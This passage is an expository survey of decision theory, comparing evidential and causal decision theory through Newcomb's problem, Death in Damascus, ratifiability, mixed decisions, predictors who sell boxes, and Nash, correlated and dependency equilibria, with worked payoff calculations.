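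Other causal theories give different advice after tails. Weatherson reports that the theories of Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with the evidential choice, so their followers would also average 42. The example still supports his conclusion that defenders of evidential decision theory cannot coherently argue from average winnings, since the same argument would sometimes count against them. He isn't trying to refute the theory itself.

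He strengthens the point by replacing the payoff of 400 with x. The follower of Gallow's theory then averages (108 + x)/4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. But x matters only after heads, where both theories recommend Up for any positive x. The two choosers differ only after tails, so which of them ends up richer on average depends on a payoff that neither considers when they disagree.

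The evidential chooser runs into trouble because she decides after seeing the coin. Suppose she could commit to a plan beforehand. Her expected payoff is 127 given that she plans to say Up whatever happens, and 42 given that she plans to say Up after heads and Down after tails. By the evidential rule, she would then choose the first plan. But after tails, saying Up is worth 34 to her and saying Down is worth 44, so she would abandon the plan unless she were bound to it.

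A partly random plan wouldn't help her. Suppose she planned to say Up after tails with probability s, and the demon could foresee s and guessed whichever side was more likely. For any s below 1, hearing "Up" would make heads more likely, so he would guess heads. Her average would be 42 − 2s, which falls towards 40 as s approaches 1 and jumps to 127 only at s = 1.

Ian Wells had earlier described a two-step case in which evidential choosers do worse because they pay to avoid making a later choice. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, since evidential and causal choosers expect to act differently later and so begin with different evidence. Weatherson answers that their evidence also differs in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If that difference makes comparisons unfair, it also undermines the argument Ahmed wants to use. In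 Weatherson's own game, both choosers have the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads, so Ahmed's objection doesn't apply.

### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

Some philosophers think that a careful evidential decision theorist would take both boxes anyway. Ellery Eells's argument for this is known as the "tickle" defence. The name comes from an imaginary case in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she feels it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Eells and Jeffrey thought that knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, called a "metatickle", could have the same effect.

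Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks how an agent would acquire this knowledge while deliberating. In the paper's models, the agent becomes more confident that she will do whichever act currently looks better, and as she learns about herself, the correlation between her act and the money weakens. With the usual Newcomb prizes, taking one box has the higher evidential value only if the million is more probable given that choice than given taking both boxes, by more than 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000).

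Skyrms had found that an agent need not end up two-boxing even if the correlation vanishes as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever act it is. In his model, an agent who starts out undecided sees a strong correlation and leans towards one box. As she becomes more certain, the correlation weakens, until the difference in probability falls to 0.001 and the two acts tie. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box. An agent who starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

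An agent who is stuck between two acts in this way is undecided. This is different from flipping a coin, because she has no device that will pick an act with the probabilities at which she stopped.

Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop deliberating when the acts tie, because she may still have something to learn if her act is still correlated with the contents of the box. He therefore lets the correlation keep shrinking as she deliberates, however certain she is about her choice. In the simplest version, the probability of the million given one act and its probability given the other always add up to one. The rows below show four points in her deliberation.

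| Probability of the million if she takes one box | If she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

She may lean towards one box at first, but after the third row she moves towards taking both and ends up certain that she will. The even odds in the last row result from the simplifying assumption. In the more general version, she may instead become certain that the million is missing whatever she does, but she still takes both boxes.

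If Huttegger is right, a reflective evidential decision theorist has no reason to flip a coin in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In the last row, a fair flip that gave her no new evidence about the prediction would be worth $500,500, less than taking both boxes.

Huttegger's argument depends on the agent being able to discover everything about herself that the predictor used. He accepts that the predictor might know more about how she makes decisions than she does. He says such an agent does not act "with integrity", meaning something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts influences her choice. Her act may then remain evidence about what is in the box until the end of her deliberation, and she may take only one box.

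Lewis had objected that decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell exactly how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that causal decision theory is also demanding, because its users must have credences about every relevant causal relationship. This reply is fair if the question is what an ideal agent would do, but it is less helpful to somebody who faces an accurate predictor and does not know why she is predictable.

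Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem excludes Huttegger's ending, because it requires that nothing the participant learns while deliberating, including her own inclinations, changes how accurate she thinks the prediction is given her choice. If her reasoning takes her to the last row of the table, she is no longer facing the problem Neal defines. Neal also recommends taking both boxes in realistic cases, but on causal grounds and with the correlation still in place.

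In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) tests Huttegger's model on a version of the Death in Damascus story. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has probably foreseen which she will do. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees.

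V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

Fleeing is therefore better when x + y is less than 0.9, and staying is better when it is more. Khan thinks the most plausible way for the correlation to disappear is for x and y to move towards each other by equal amounts. Their sum then stays the same, so the act that looked better at the start still looks better at the end, however long Tereza deliberates.

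Suppose Death is 99% reliable whichever she chooses, so that x is 0.01 and y is 0.99. Deliberation moves both to 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she becomes certain to stay. If he foresees flight only 85% of the time, y starts at 0.85 and both move to 0.43. Staying is then worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, so she becomes certain to flee. In Newcomb's problem, the better act depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and deliberation removes that difference whatever their starting values.

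James Joyce's causal theory instead advises Tereza to flee with probability 0.474 if she has a device that can choose for her. Khan shows that Huttegger's evidential agent could reach this answer through deliberation only in two special cases. In the first, x and y add up to exactly 0.9 and she starts with a 0.474 probability of fleeing, so deliberation does not change her choice. In the second, x and y change by unequal amounts and at just the right speed relative to her changing confidence. Khan considers this agreement contrived and concludes that the tickle defence has so far failed to reconcile the two theories.

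That conclusion does not undermine Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem, and he never claimed that the theories would agree in every case. Causal decision theorists also disagree about Tereza. Khan reports that Gibbard and Harper think it is correct that their theory gives her no stable choice, so there is no single causal answer for an evidential agent to match.

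## The causal value of a coin flip

A causal decision theorist weights the states by the same credences whether she is considering one act, another act or a coin flip between them. Unlike an evidential decision theorist, she doesn't have to ask what her decision to flip reveals about the other agent.

### Why the flip is an average

The standard argument against flipping carries over to causal value on two assumptions. Flipping must have no effect of its own, either on the state or on what an act brings in that state, and the coin must be independent of the states. In each state S, the flip is then worth p · u(A, S) + (1 − p) · u(B, S), and weighting these values by her credences in the states gives

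U(flip) = p · U(A) + (1 − p) · U(B)

The flip is therefore worth exactly as much as either act if they tie, and less than the better one otherwise.

Unlike the evidential average, the causal average holds even if the acts the agent can choose outright are excellent evidence about what her twin will do, because she doesn't use that evidence when she compares her options.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, derives the same average for two-player games in which the other player may also randomise. The agent divides her credence among the other player's possible plans, each of which gives a chance to each of his acts. Her choice doesn't alter those chances, so she needs only her overall credence that he will do each act.

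Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the picnic game, in which each twin gets 1 if one brings bread and the other brings wine, and 0 otherwise. Let q be the woman's credence that her twin will bring wine. Bringing bread then has a causal value of q, bringing wine has a causal value of 1 − q, and a fair flip is worth their average, 0.5. Either q or 1 − q is at least 0.5, so one of the outright acts is at least as good as the flip. If she is 80% confident that he will bring wine, she should bring bread. Now suppose she is an evidential decision theorist with a perfect twin who follows the same plan, flipping his own coin if she flips hers. She would value either outright act at 0, because he would bring the same thing, and the flip at 0.5, so she would flip even if doing so reduced her payoff by 0.4.

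In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the two options never tie for a causal decision theorist. If her credence that her twin cooperates is q, a fair coin flip is worth (1 + q)/2 less than defecting. In Newcomb's problem, a fair flip is worth $500 less than taking both boxes.

### Death in Damascus

Somerset Maugham used an old story about Death in his 1934 play *Sheppey*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. That night the man rides a camel to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

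In Gibbard and Harper's 1978 version, the man also knows how Death makes his appointments. Death writes them in a book weeks ahead, based on very accurate predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man therefore regards being in either city as strong evidence that Death will be there too.

Suppose a woman in his position values surviving at 10 and dying at 0. Let x be her credence that the book says Aleppo. Her choice can't change the book, so the causal values are

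U(stay in Damascus) = 10x

U(go to Aleppo) = 10(1 − x)

If x is more than 1/2, staying looks better. But as she makes up her mind to stay, she gains evidence that the book lists Damascus, so x falls and going to Aleppo looks better. If she then decides to go, x rises and staying looks better again. Her changing credence reverses the ranking of her options, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where her credence about the box also changes as she deliberates but taking both boxes stays ahead throughout.

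An evidential decision theorist avoids this problem because she is indifferent between the cities. She expects to meet Death in whichever one she chooses, so she values each at about 0.

### Ratifiable choices

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. The idea comes from Jeffrey, and Harper gives it a causal form. Let U_A(B) be the causal value of option B, using the credences the agent would have if she were sure of doing A. Then A is ratifiable if

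U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every option B

Staying in Damascus fails this test. If Death's predictions are perfect and she is sure she will stay, then staying is worth 0 and going to Aleppo is worth 10. Going to Aleppo fails in the same way.

A fair coin flip is ratifiable if Death can foresee her plan but not how the coin will land. When she is sure that she will flip, she has no reason to expect Death in one city rather than the other, so staying, going and flipping are all worth 5, and no option beats the flip. Harper compares this with the standard advice for a game against an opponent who wants her to lose. A fair flip gives her an even chance of surviving wherever Death waits. If she instead stayed with probability 0.6, Death could wait in Damascus and reduce her chance to 0.4.

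Harper proposes that an agent should consider only her ratifiable options and choose the one with the highest causal value. He accepts that causal decision theory gives no recommendation if she has none. He argues that an agent who commits to an unratifiable option immediately gains evidence that the commitment is irrational. By contrast, *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) defends a choice in Death in Damascus as rational although it is not ratifiable.

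Harper's rule would give strange advice if it applied only to outright acts. In an example he takes from Skyrms, a very good predictor hides money under three shells, and the agent can keep whatever is under the shell she lifts.

| | Predicted first shell | Predicted second shell | Predicted third shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the first shell | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Lift the second shell | $0 | $10 | $200 |
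| Lift the third shell | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Lifting the first shell is the only ratifiable outright act, but it brings only ten cents. Unless she is more than 99.86% confident that the predictor predicted it, lifting one of the other shells has a higher causal value. Harper's solution is to lift the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3. If she expects the predictor to have prepared for each shell with those same probabilities, lifting either one is worth about $73.33, so the plan is ratifiable.

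Harper applies the same approach to a game that Reed Richter had offered as an objection to causal decision theory. Two partners each get 10 if both choose the first of two acts, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose the second. Each expects the other to choose as she does. Richter thought it obvious that they should choose the first act and take the 10, but that choice isn't ratifiable, because an agent who is sure that her partner will choose the first act would get 100 by choosing the second. Harper recommends choosing the first act with probability 0.924. If her partner follows the same plan with a private coin, she gets 16.8 on average, more than the 10 from Richter's choice.

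These plans work only if the other agent tracks the plan and not the act. If Richter's partner always did the same thing as the agent, Harper's plan would give the agent 10 with probability 0.924 and −1,000 otherwise, an average of about −66. If the predictor could foresee which shell the agent would lift, she would get $10 or $20, with an average of about $13.33.

### Deliberation that ends in a mixed decision

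Skyrms's model of deliberation describes how an agent might arrive at such a plan. She starts with a credence that she will do each act, and with corresponding credences about the states. She then calculates each act's causal value and compares it with the value of her state of indecision. Skyrms takes this value to be the average of the acts' values, weighted by her credences that she will do them. She becomes more confident that she will do any act that beats this average, revises her credences about the states to match, and calculates again. She stops when no act beats the average.

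Suppose the woman in Damascus is 60% confident that she will stay, and so 60% confident that Death will be there. Staying is worth 4 and going is worth 6, so her indecision is worth 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 6 = 4.8. Going is worth more than that, so she leans towards going. If she leans too far, staying becomes the better option and she leans back. She settles only when she is equally confident of either choice, when staying and going are each worth 5.

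The philosopher Frank Arntzenius built on this model in 2008. He held that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision, a principle he named after Edith Piaf. He proposed that an agent whose deliberation settles between two acts should make a "mixed decision", a plan that gives each act the probability at which she settled. Harper thinks such an agent may not need a coin, because she has "reasoned [herself] into becoming a chance device". If she has to act, some process in her will break the tie, and she is as likely to stay as to go.

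James Joyce accepts the deliberation but denies that it must end in a mixed decision. On his view, a causal decision theorist should use all the free evidence she has, including evidence about what she will do, before she chooses. If the acts then tie, she may pick either, though she will regret whichever she picks.

### Two boxes, and a predictor of acts

Plommer objects that Arntzenius's mixed decisions can be far worse than the averaging formula implies. In Plommer's example, a game show contestant may open one of two boxes. The host has put $100 in the box he predicted she would not open, and she gets an extra $10 for opening box A, whatever it contains.

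| | $100 is in A | $100 is in B |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | 110 | 10 |
| Open B | 0 | 100 |

If her credence that the $100 is in A is c, then opening A is worth 100c + 10 and opening B is worth 100(1 − c). These are equal when c is 9/20. She has that credence when she is 11/20 confident that she will open A, since she then thinks it 11/20 likely that the host put the money in B. Under Arntzenius's method, she should therefore open A with probability 11/20, and this plan is worth 55, the same as opening either box.

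Plommer agrees with that figure if the host can foresee only her plan. In his version of this case, the host puts the money in B if her probability of opening A is above 11/20, and in A if it is below. If it is exactly 11/20, he randomises independently of her choice, putting the money in A with probability 9/20. If the host can instead foresee which box she will open, she never finds the $100.

| What happens to her | Payoff | Host foresees only the plan | Host foresees the act |
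|---|---|---|---|
| Opens A and finds $100 | 110 | 99/400 | 0 |
| Opens A and finds nothing | 10 | 121/400 | 11/20 |
| Opens B and finds $100 | 100 | 99/400 | 0 |
| Opens B and finds nothing | 0 | 81/400 | 9/20 |
| Value of the plan | | 55 | 5.5 |

(Plommer's draft prints 101/400 for the chance of opening B and finding $100, but 9/20 times 11/20 is 99/400.)

With either host, she is 9/20 confident that the money is in A, so opening either box outright has a causal value of 55. The averaging formula applies only if the coin is independent of the states. When the host can foresee the act, her device picks A exactly when the money is in B, so averaging 55 and 55 gives the wrong answer.

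Plommer argues that 5.5 is the plan's causal value as well as its evidential value for someone who is sure she will follow it, even though he relies on a correlation between the device and the money. If she is sure both that she will follow the plan and that she won't find the $100, she must also be sure that she wouldn't find it if she followed the plan. More generally, when an agent is certain she will take an option, she expects whatever she thinks that option would bring about.

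So no mixed decision is ratifiable when the host foresees acts. If the agent is sure she will open A with probability p, her plan is worth 10p. Opening A outright would be worth 110 − 100p and opening B outright would be worth 100p, both more than 10p for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The outright acts aren't ratifiable either, since an agent who is sure she will open one box thinks the money is in the other.

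Plommer also evaluates switching from one mixed decision to another. One can picture her device as a spinner that lands anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, so that she opens A if it lands below p. If she switched from p to a different probability q, her act would change only if the spinner landed between the two. The host would then have predicted the wrong box, and she would find the $100. The new plan is therefore worth 10q + 100|p − q|. From 11/20, switching to 13/20 would be worth 16.5, but switching to either act with certainty would be worth 55, so she would always rather stop randomising.

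The objection is less convincing when no predictor is involved. Andy Egan's psychopath button kills all psychopaths. In Plommer's version, Paul gets 10 if he presses the button and isn't a psychopath, −100 if he presses it and is one, and 0 if he doesn't press it. He is 95% confident that he is a psychopath if he presses it and 5% confident if he doesn't. Deliberation leads him to press it with probability 1/22, at which point pressing and not pressing both have a causal value of 0. But if the correlation holds even when a random device determines whether he presses, pressing with probability 1/22 is worth about −4.3.

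It is hard to see how a die roll could be correlated with Paul's mental health. Plommer replies that without this correlation, pressing the button would not be evidence that Paul is a psychopath, which contradicts the description of the case. But pressing the button outright could be evidence about Paul even if pressing it because of a die roll is not, just as cooperating outright can be evidence about a twin when cooperating because of a coin flip is not. Plommer also replies, more simply, that he means the version of the case in which the correlation extends to the die. That version is consistent, but a real button would probably not work that way.

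Plommer's view is close to Joyce's. He accepts that a rational agent's credences should settle where the outright acts tie, and that she may then do either. He rejects Joyce's further claim that she may also choose any mixture of them, since every mixture is worse against a predictor of acts. He also denies that rational choices must be ratifiable, arguing that nobody can be obliged to make a ratifiable choice when none exists.

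### A coin for sale

In 2014, Arif Ahmed added a merchant to Death in Damascus and offered the result as a counterexample to causal decision theory. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin, and the traveller will go to Aleppo if it lands heads and stay in Damascus if tails. Death can foresee whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land. The table uses the same utilities as before, and f is the fee.

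| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | −f | 10 − f | 10 − f | −f |

If Death predicts outright choices almost perfectly, she has almost no chance of surviving if she chooses a city herself, but an even chance if she buys the toss. The evidential value of her best option therefore rises from about 0 to 5 − f, and she should pay any fee f up to almost 5.

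For the causal calculation, let x again be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. The coin is fair and independent of Death's location, so the four columns have probabilities x/2, x/2, (1 − x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Staying is worth 10x, going is worth 10(1 − x), and the toss is worth 5 − f whatever x is. At least one of staying and going is worth 5 or more, so a causal decision theorist will not pay any fee for the toss.

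Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's argument in three premises:

- Causal decision theory does not recommend buying the toss.
- Buying the toss is the only rational thing to do.
- A decision theory that fails to recommend the only rational thing to do in this case is not the correct one.

The calculation above proves the first premise for anyone who simply maximises causal value. Lu accepts it and replies mainly to the second premise. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares also accept the counterexample and use it to motivate a different decision theory.

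One reply is that the traveller has no reason to pay the merchant, because she can randomise for free. She could toss her own penny, or stop deliberating when the two cities seem equally good and let her indecision resolve itself. This reply works only if Death can't foresee which city the penny or her indecision will lead her to choose, and Ahmed's example assumes that he can.

Lu finds that assumption hard to make sense of. If causal deliberation leaves the traveller undecided, even she can't tell where she will go, so it is hard to see how Death could. A statistical model fitted to her past behaviour wouldn't help him, because nothing in her past resembles this meeting. If she had met Death before, she would probably be dead. Lu argues that simulating her reasoning wouldn't help either, because a perfect simulation would reach the same tie as she does and could go no further.

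This answer is incomplete, because Death could also simulate whatever breaks the tie. When the traveller can't decide, she might choose the city she thought of last. She may not know this about herself, but someone with a detailed model of her might.

Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalty kicks. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar on her hand. The first goalkeeper watches her movements as she runs up, so the gadget stops him from reading them and raises her chance of scoring to a half. The second chooses a side as soon as she walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is obviously useless against the second goalkeeper, since he has already made his choice. He suggests that people who want to buy the merchant's coin are imagining that Death is like the first goalkeeper, when Death is really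 like the second.

This may explain why some people have the intuition, but an evidential decision theorist would use the gadget against both goalkeepers. If the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots and can't foresee what the gadget will do, kickers who use it score about half the time and the others score once in a hundred. The example doesn't give the evidential decision theorist a new reason to ignore that record. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death can predict them and they can't randomise freely, but he blames their situation rather than their theory.

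In a 2017 post, also called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers more systematically what Death can foresee. He distinguishes the merchant's coin from whatever resolves the traveller's own indecision. The table gives the average payoffs he assigns to the two kinds of chooser. He at first assumes that the causal chooser ends up undecided between the cities.

| What Death can foresee | Causal chooser | Evidential chooser |
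|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how she resolves her indecision | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's example is the third row, and Schwarz points out that the causal chooser does better in the first two. But in those rows she can randomise for free by remaining undecided, which the evidential chooser doesn't do. If remaining undecided counted as an option, the evidential chooser would value it at 5 in both rows and choose it too.

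Schwarz then argues that in Ahmed's example a causal decision theorist wouldn't settle on indecision after all. His reason resembles Plommer's objection to mixed decisions. If Death can foresee how she will resolve her indecision, she is certain to die if she stays undecided. Indecision is then worth 0, while each city is worth 5 and the toss 5 − f, so every other option looks better to her. She can't settle on buying the toss either. If she were sure she would buy it, she would think Death equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo would save the fee. No choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz later made the same criticism of Skyrms's model, which he finds implausible whenever someone can predict how the agent's indecision will end.

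The second premise looks less obvious on this view. Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus are clearly bad choices, and people may infer that the toss must be rational because one of the options must be. Schwarz tests this by supposing that the toss requires losing both arms. An evidential decision theorist would still choose the toss if she valued her arms at less than half her life. But someone who is sure that she is about to choose it can see that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same even chance of survival and let her keep her arms.

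He admits that it is awkward for a theory to permit none of the options. A causal decision theorist could accept that her theory gives no verdict here, or add a rule for choosing among unstable options. If the rule ranked each option by its value once she was sure of taking it, the toss would rank first, at 5 − f against 0 for either city. The amended theory would then give the same answer as Ahmed, so the first premise would be false of it.

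Risk aversion doesn't help here, although Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses Lara Buchak's theory of it to defend causal decision theory in a similar-looking case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. In that case, an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If a predictor expects her to take a box, he has put $100 in the other one. If he expects her to take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box. The causal values of the boxes always add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more, and an agent who simply maximises causal value never takes the envelope.

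Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Solomon uses the square of the probability. If the agent is 50% confident that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and 25% confident for each box, a box is worth 50 · 0.75² + 50 · 0.25² = 31.25, so she prefers the certain $40.

In Ahmed's case, she has no safe option to prefer. Solomon leaves out the fee and supposes that Death can't foresee that she will use the coin. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, every option gives her an even chance of surviving, so with the squared weights each is worth 10 · 0.5² = 2.5. If she thinks one city is safer, going there gives her more than an even chance, and any rule that ranks options higher for a better chance of survival will rank that city above the coin.

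Solomon argues that if the agent thinks she is equally likely to choose the right city or the wrong one, she has no reason to prefer a coin's definite 50% chance of dying, even if she dislikes risk. Without the coin, her chance of dying is either 1 or 0, depending on which city she would choose. The coin makes it exactly 1/2, which improves her position if she would have chosen the wrong city and worsens it by the same amount if she would have chosen the right one.

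### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist could walk away, so she can't complain, as she can about Death, that she was offered only bad options. This makes the case a stronger challenge than the charge that causal choosers end up poorer than others in Newcomb's problem. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not purchase. The seller's predictions are right with probability 0.75.

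Whichever box the buyer purchases, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. His expected gain is 0.25 · $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidential decision theorist buys nothing.

Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 · $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he can tell that the box is probably empty.

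The loss becomes certain if the seller offers him a way out. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. He treats that purchase as a fact about the future, not a choice he is making now, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidential decision theorist who expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

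The seller doesn't have to be a very good predictor. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, while the seller gains 1 − 0.45 · 2.10, or $0.055, on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

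The buyer could protect himself with a coin that the seller can't foresee. If he let a fair coin choose a box, the chosen box would contain money at least half the time, and he would gain at least $0.50 on average. But ordinary causal decision theory doesn't require him to do this. By the averaging formula, flipping the coin is never better than choosing the better box, and it is as good only if the two boxes tie. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory and still loses money. If the seller always put an extra cent in the first box, the buyer might not even regard the boxes as tied.

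A causal theory requires him to randomise only if it adds a further condition, such as ratifiability. None of his non-random options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one box, he would rather have the other, and if he is sure he will buy neither, he thinks both are probably full, so he would rather buy one. Choosing between the boxes with a fair coin is ratifiable, provided the seller can't predict how it will land.

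The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will use a coin. No option is then ratifiable, since a buyer who is sure that he will toss a coin for a box would rather keep his dollar. She could also watch him and remove the money if she sees him toss one. The averaging formula then no longer applies, because flipping causes the money to be removed. The flip is worth about −$1, so even a buyer who likes to settle ties with a coin will choose a box outright and lose money as before.

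Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causal decision theorist might instead avoid the loss by giving up definite credences. If he considers several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and values each option by its worst case, he will buy neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he could still buy a box if he lets a coin choose which one. The boxes' chances of containing money average at least 1/2 on every distribution, so if he averages over the coin before looking for the worst case, he values a fair flip at $0.50 or more and pays for a box. This is profitable if the seller can't predict the coin, but if she correctly predicts the chosen box three times in four, he loses $0.25 on average.

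## Private coins, shared coins and equilibrium

A buyer who lets a coin choose his box is safe only if the seller can't predict how it will fall. Game theorists make a similar assumption when they define an equilibrium, a combination of plans in which no player would gain by changing only her own plan. The best-known definition gives every player a private coin. A later one lets the players' choices depend on a shared device, which allows mixtures of outcomes that private coins can't produce.

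### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is best for her given the other's plan, and any coins they flip to choose their acts are independent. Zollman illustrates this with a game in which Ann and Bob each lay a coin on the table with heads or tails up. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they differ. No pair of outright acts is an equilibrium, because the loser would rather have laid the coin the other way. If each uses a fair private device to pick a side, each wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing plans alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and acts has an equilibrium if the players can randomise like this.

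If Bob randomises, heads and tails are equally good for Ann, so she has no positive reason to randomise, as in the standard argument about coin flips. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proposed in 1995 that each player picks a definite act instead of tossing a coin, and that the probabilities are the other player's credences about which act that is.

Private information can also replace a private coin. In a simplified poker game that Zollman adapts from Richard Bellman and David Blackwell, both players stake $1 and Bob's card shows 0.5. Ann has a hidden card with a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. She may bet $2 more, and Bob can then match the bet or give up. Unless he gives up, the higher card wins. In equilibrium, Ann always bets with a card above 0.5 and bluffs half the time with a lower one. She could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, or bluff with every card below 0.25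 and never between 0.25 and 0.5. In both cases, one bet in three is a bluff, which makes matching the bet and giving up equally good for Bob.

### Correlated equilibrium in the game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can give way or drive on. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, uses the payoffs below, which Aumann preferred. The first number in each pair is hers.

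| | He gives way | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| She drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver gives way and the other drives on. In a third equilibrium, both randomise. If he gives way with probability g, her expected payoff is 6g + 2(1 − g) = 2 + 4g from giving way and 7g from driving on. These are equal when g is 2/3. If both give way with probability 2/3, each gets 14/3 on average, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

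In 1974, Aumann introduced a mediator. Suppose she picks one of the three pairs of actions that avoid a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only his or her own action. If both obey, each gets an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Private coins can't produce this lottery, because if each driver independently drove on with probability 1/3, they would sometimes crash.

To see whether the woman should obey, suppose first that the mediator tells her to give way. The mediator has then picked either the pair in which both give way or the one in which only she does, so the man is equally likely to give way or drive on.

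Give way: 1/2 · 6 + 1/2 · 2 = 4

Drive on: 1/2 · 7 + 1/2 · 0 = 3.5

If the mediator instead tells her to drive on, she knows he will give way, so she gets 7 by driving on and 6 by giving way. She should obey in both cases, and so should he. Aumann called an arrangement like this a correlated equilibrium.

Each driver must hear only her own half of the recommendation. If she knew that the mediator had told both of them to give way, she would drive on and get 7 instead of 6. A public announcement works only if every pair of actions it might name is already a Nash equilibrium. A fair public coin could therefore decide who gives way, for an expected payoff of 4.5 to each driver, but it could not produce the 5.

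The mediator can do slightly better by telling both to give way half the time and picking each one-sided pair a quarter of the time. Each driver then gets 5.25. A driver told to give way now thinks the other will do the same with probability 2/3, so obeying and disobeying are both worth 14/3. If the mediator told both to give way any more often, at least one driver would gain by disobeying.

### Why Aumann's test is causal

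In general, a recommendation to do A passes Aumann's test if, for every alternative B,

P(S₁ | told A)·u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | told A)·u(A, Sₙ) ≥ P(S₁ | told A)·u(B, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | told A)·u(B, Sₙ)

where the states are the other player's acts. The same probabilities appear on both sides. The woman learns something about the other driver from her message, but when she considers disobeying it, she holds his act fixed. This is how a causal decision theorist compares acts, and it resembles the test of whether a choice is ratifiable.

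An evidential decision theorist would reach the same figures if she thought the messages accounted for the whole correlation, because disobeying would then give her no further evidence about the other driver. But if the other driver is her twin, she may expect him to disobey if she does.

Suppose a mediator always tells the twins to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under Aumann's test, the woman compares the 3 she gets by obeying with the 5 she gets by defecting against a cooperator, so she disobeys. If she reasons evidentially and thinks her twin would disobey whenever she did, she compares 3 with 1, so she obeys. Since defecting dominates cooperating, no recommendation to cooperate passes Aumann's test, and the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

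### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn thought it absurd that rational players should always defect, even when they know they will play the game many times. In a dependency equilibrium, his alternative to Aumann's concept, each player compares expected payoffs *conditional on her own acts*. An assignment of probabilities to the pairs of acts is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every act A that has a positive probability satisfies

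P(S₁ | A)·u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A)·u(A, Sₙ) ≥ P(S₁ | B)·u(B, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | B)·u(B, Sₙ)

for every act B. Both sides are evidential values. He doesn't think of the probabilities as coin flips. They represent what others believe about each player.

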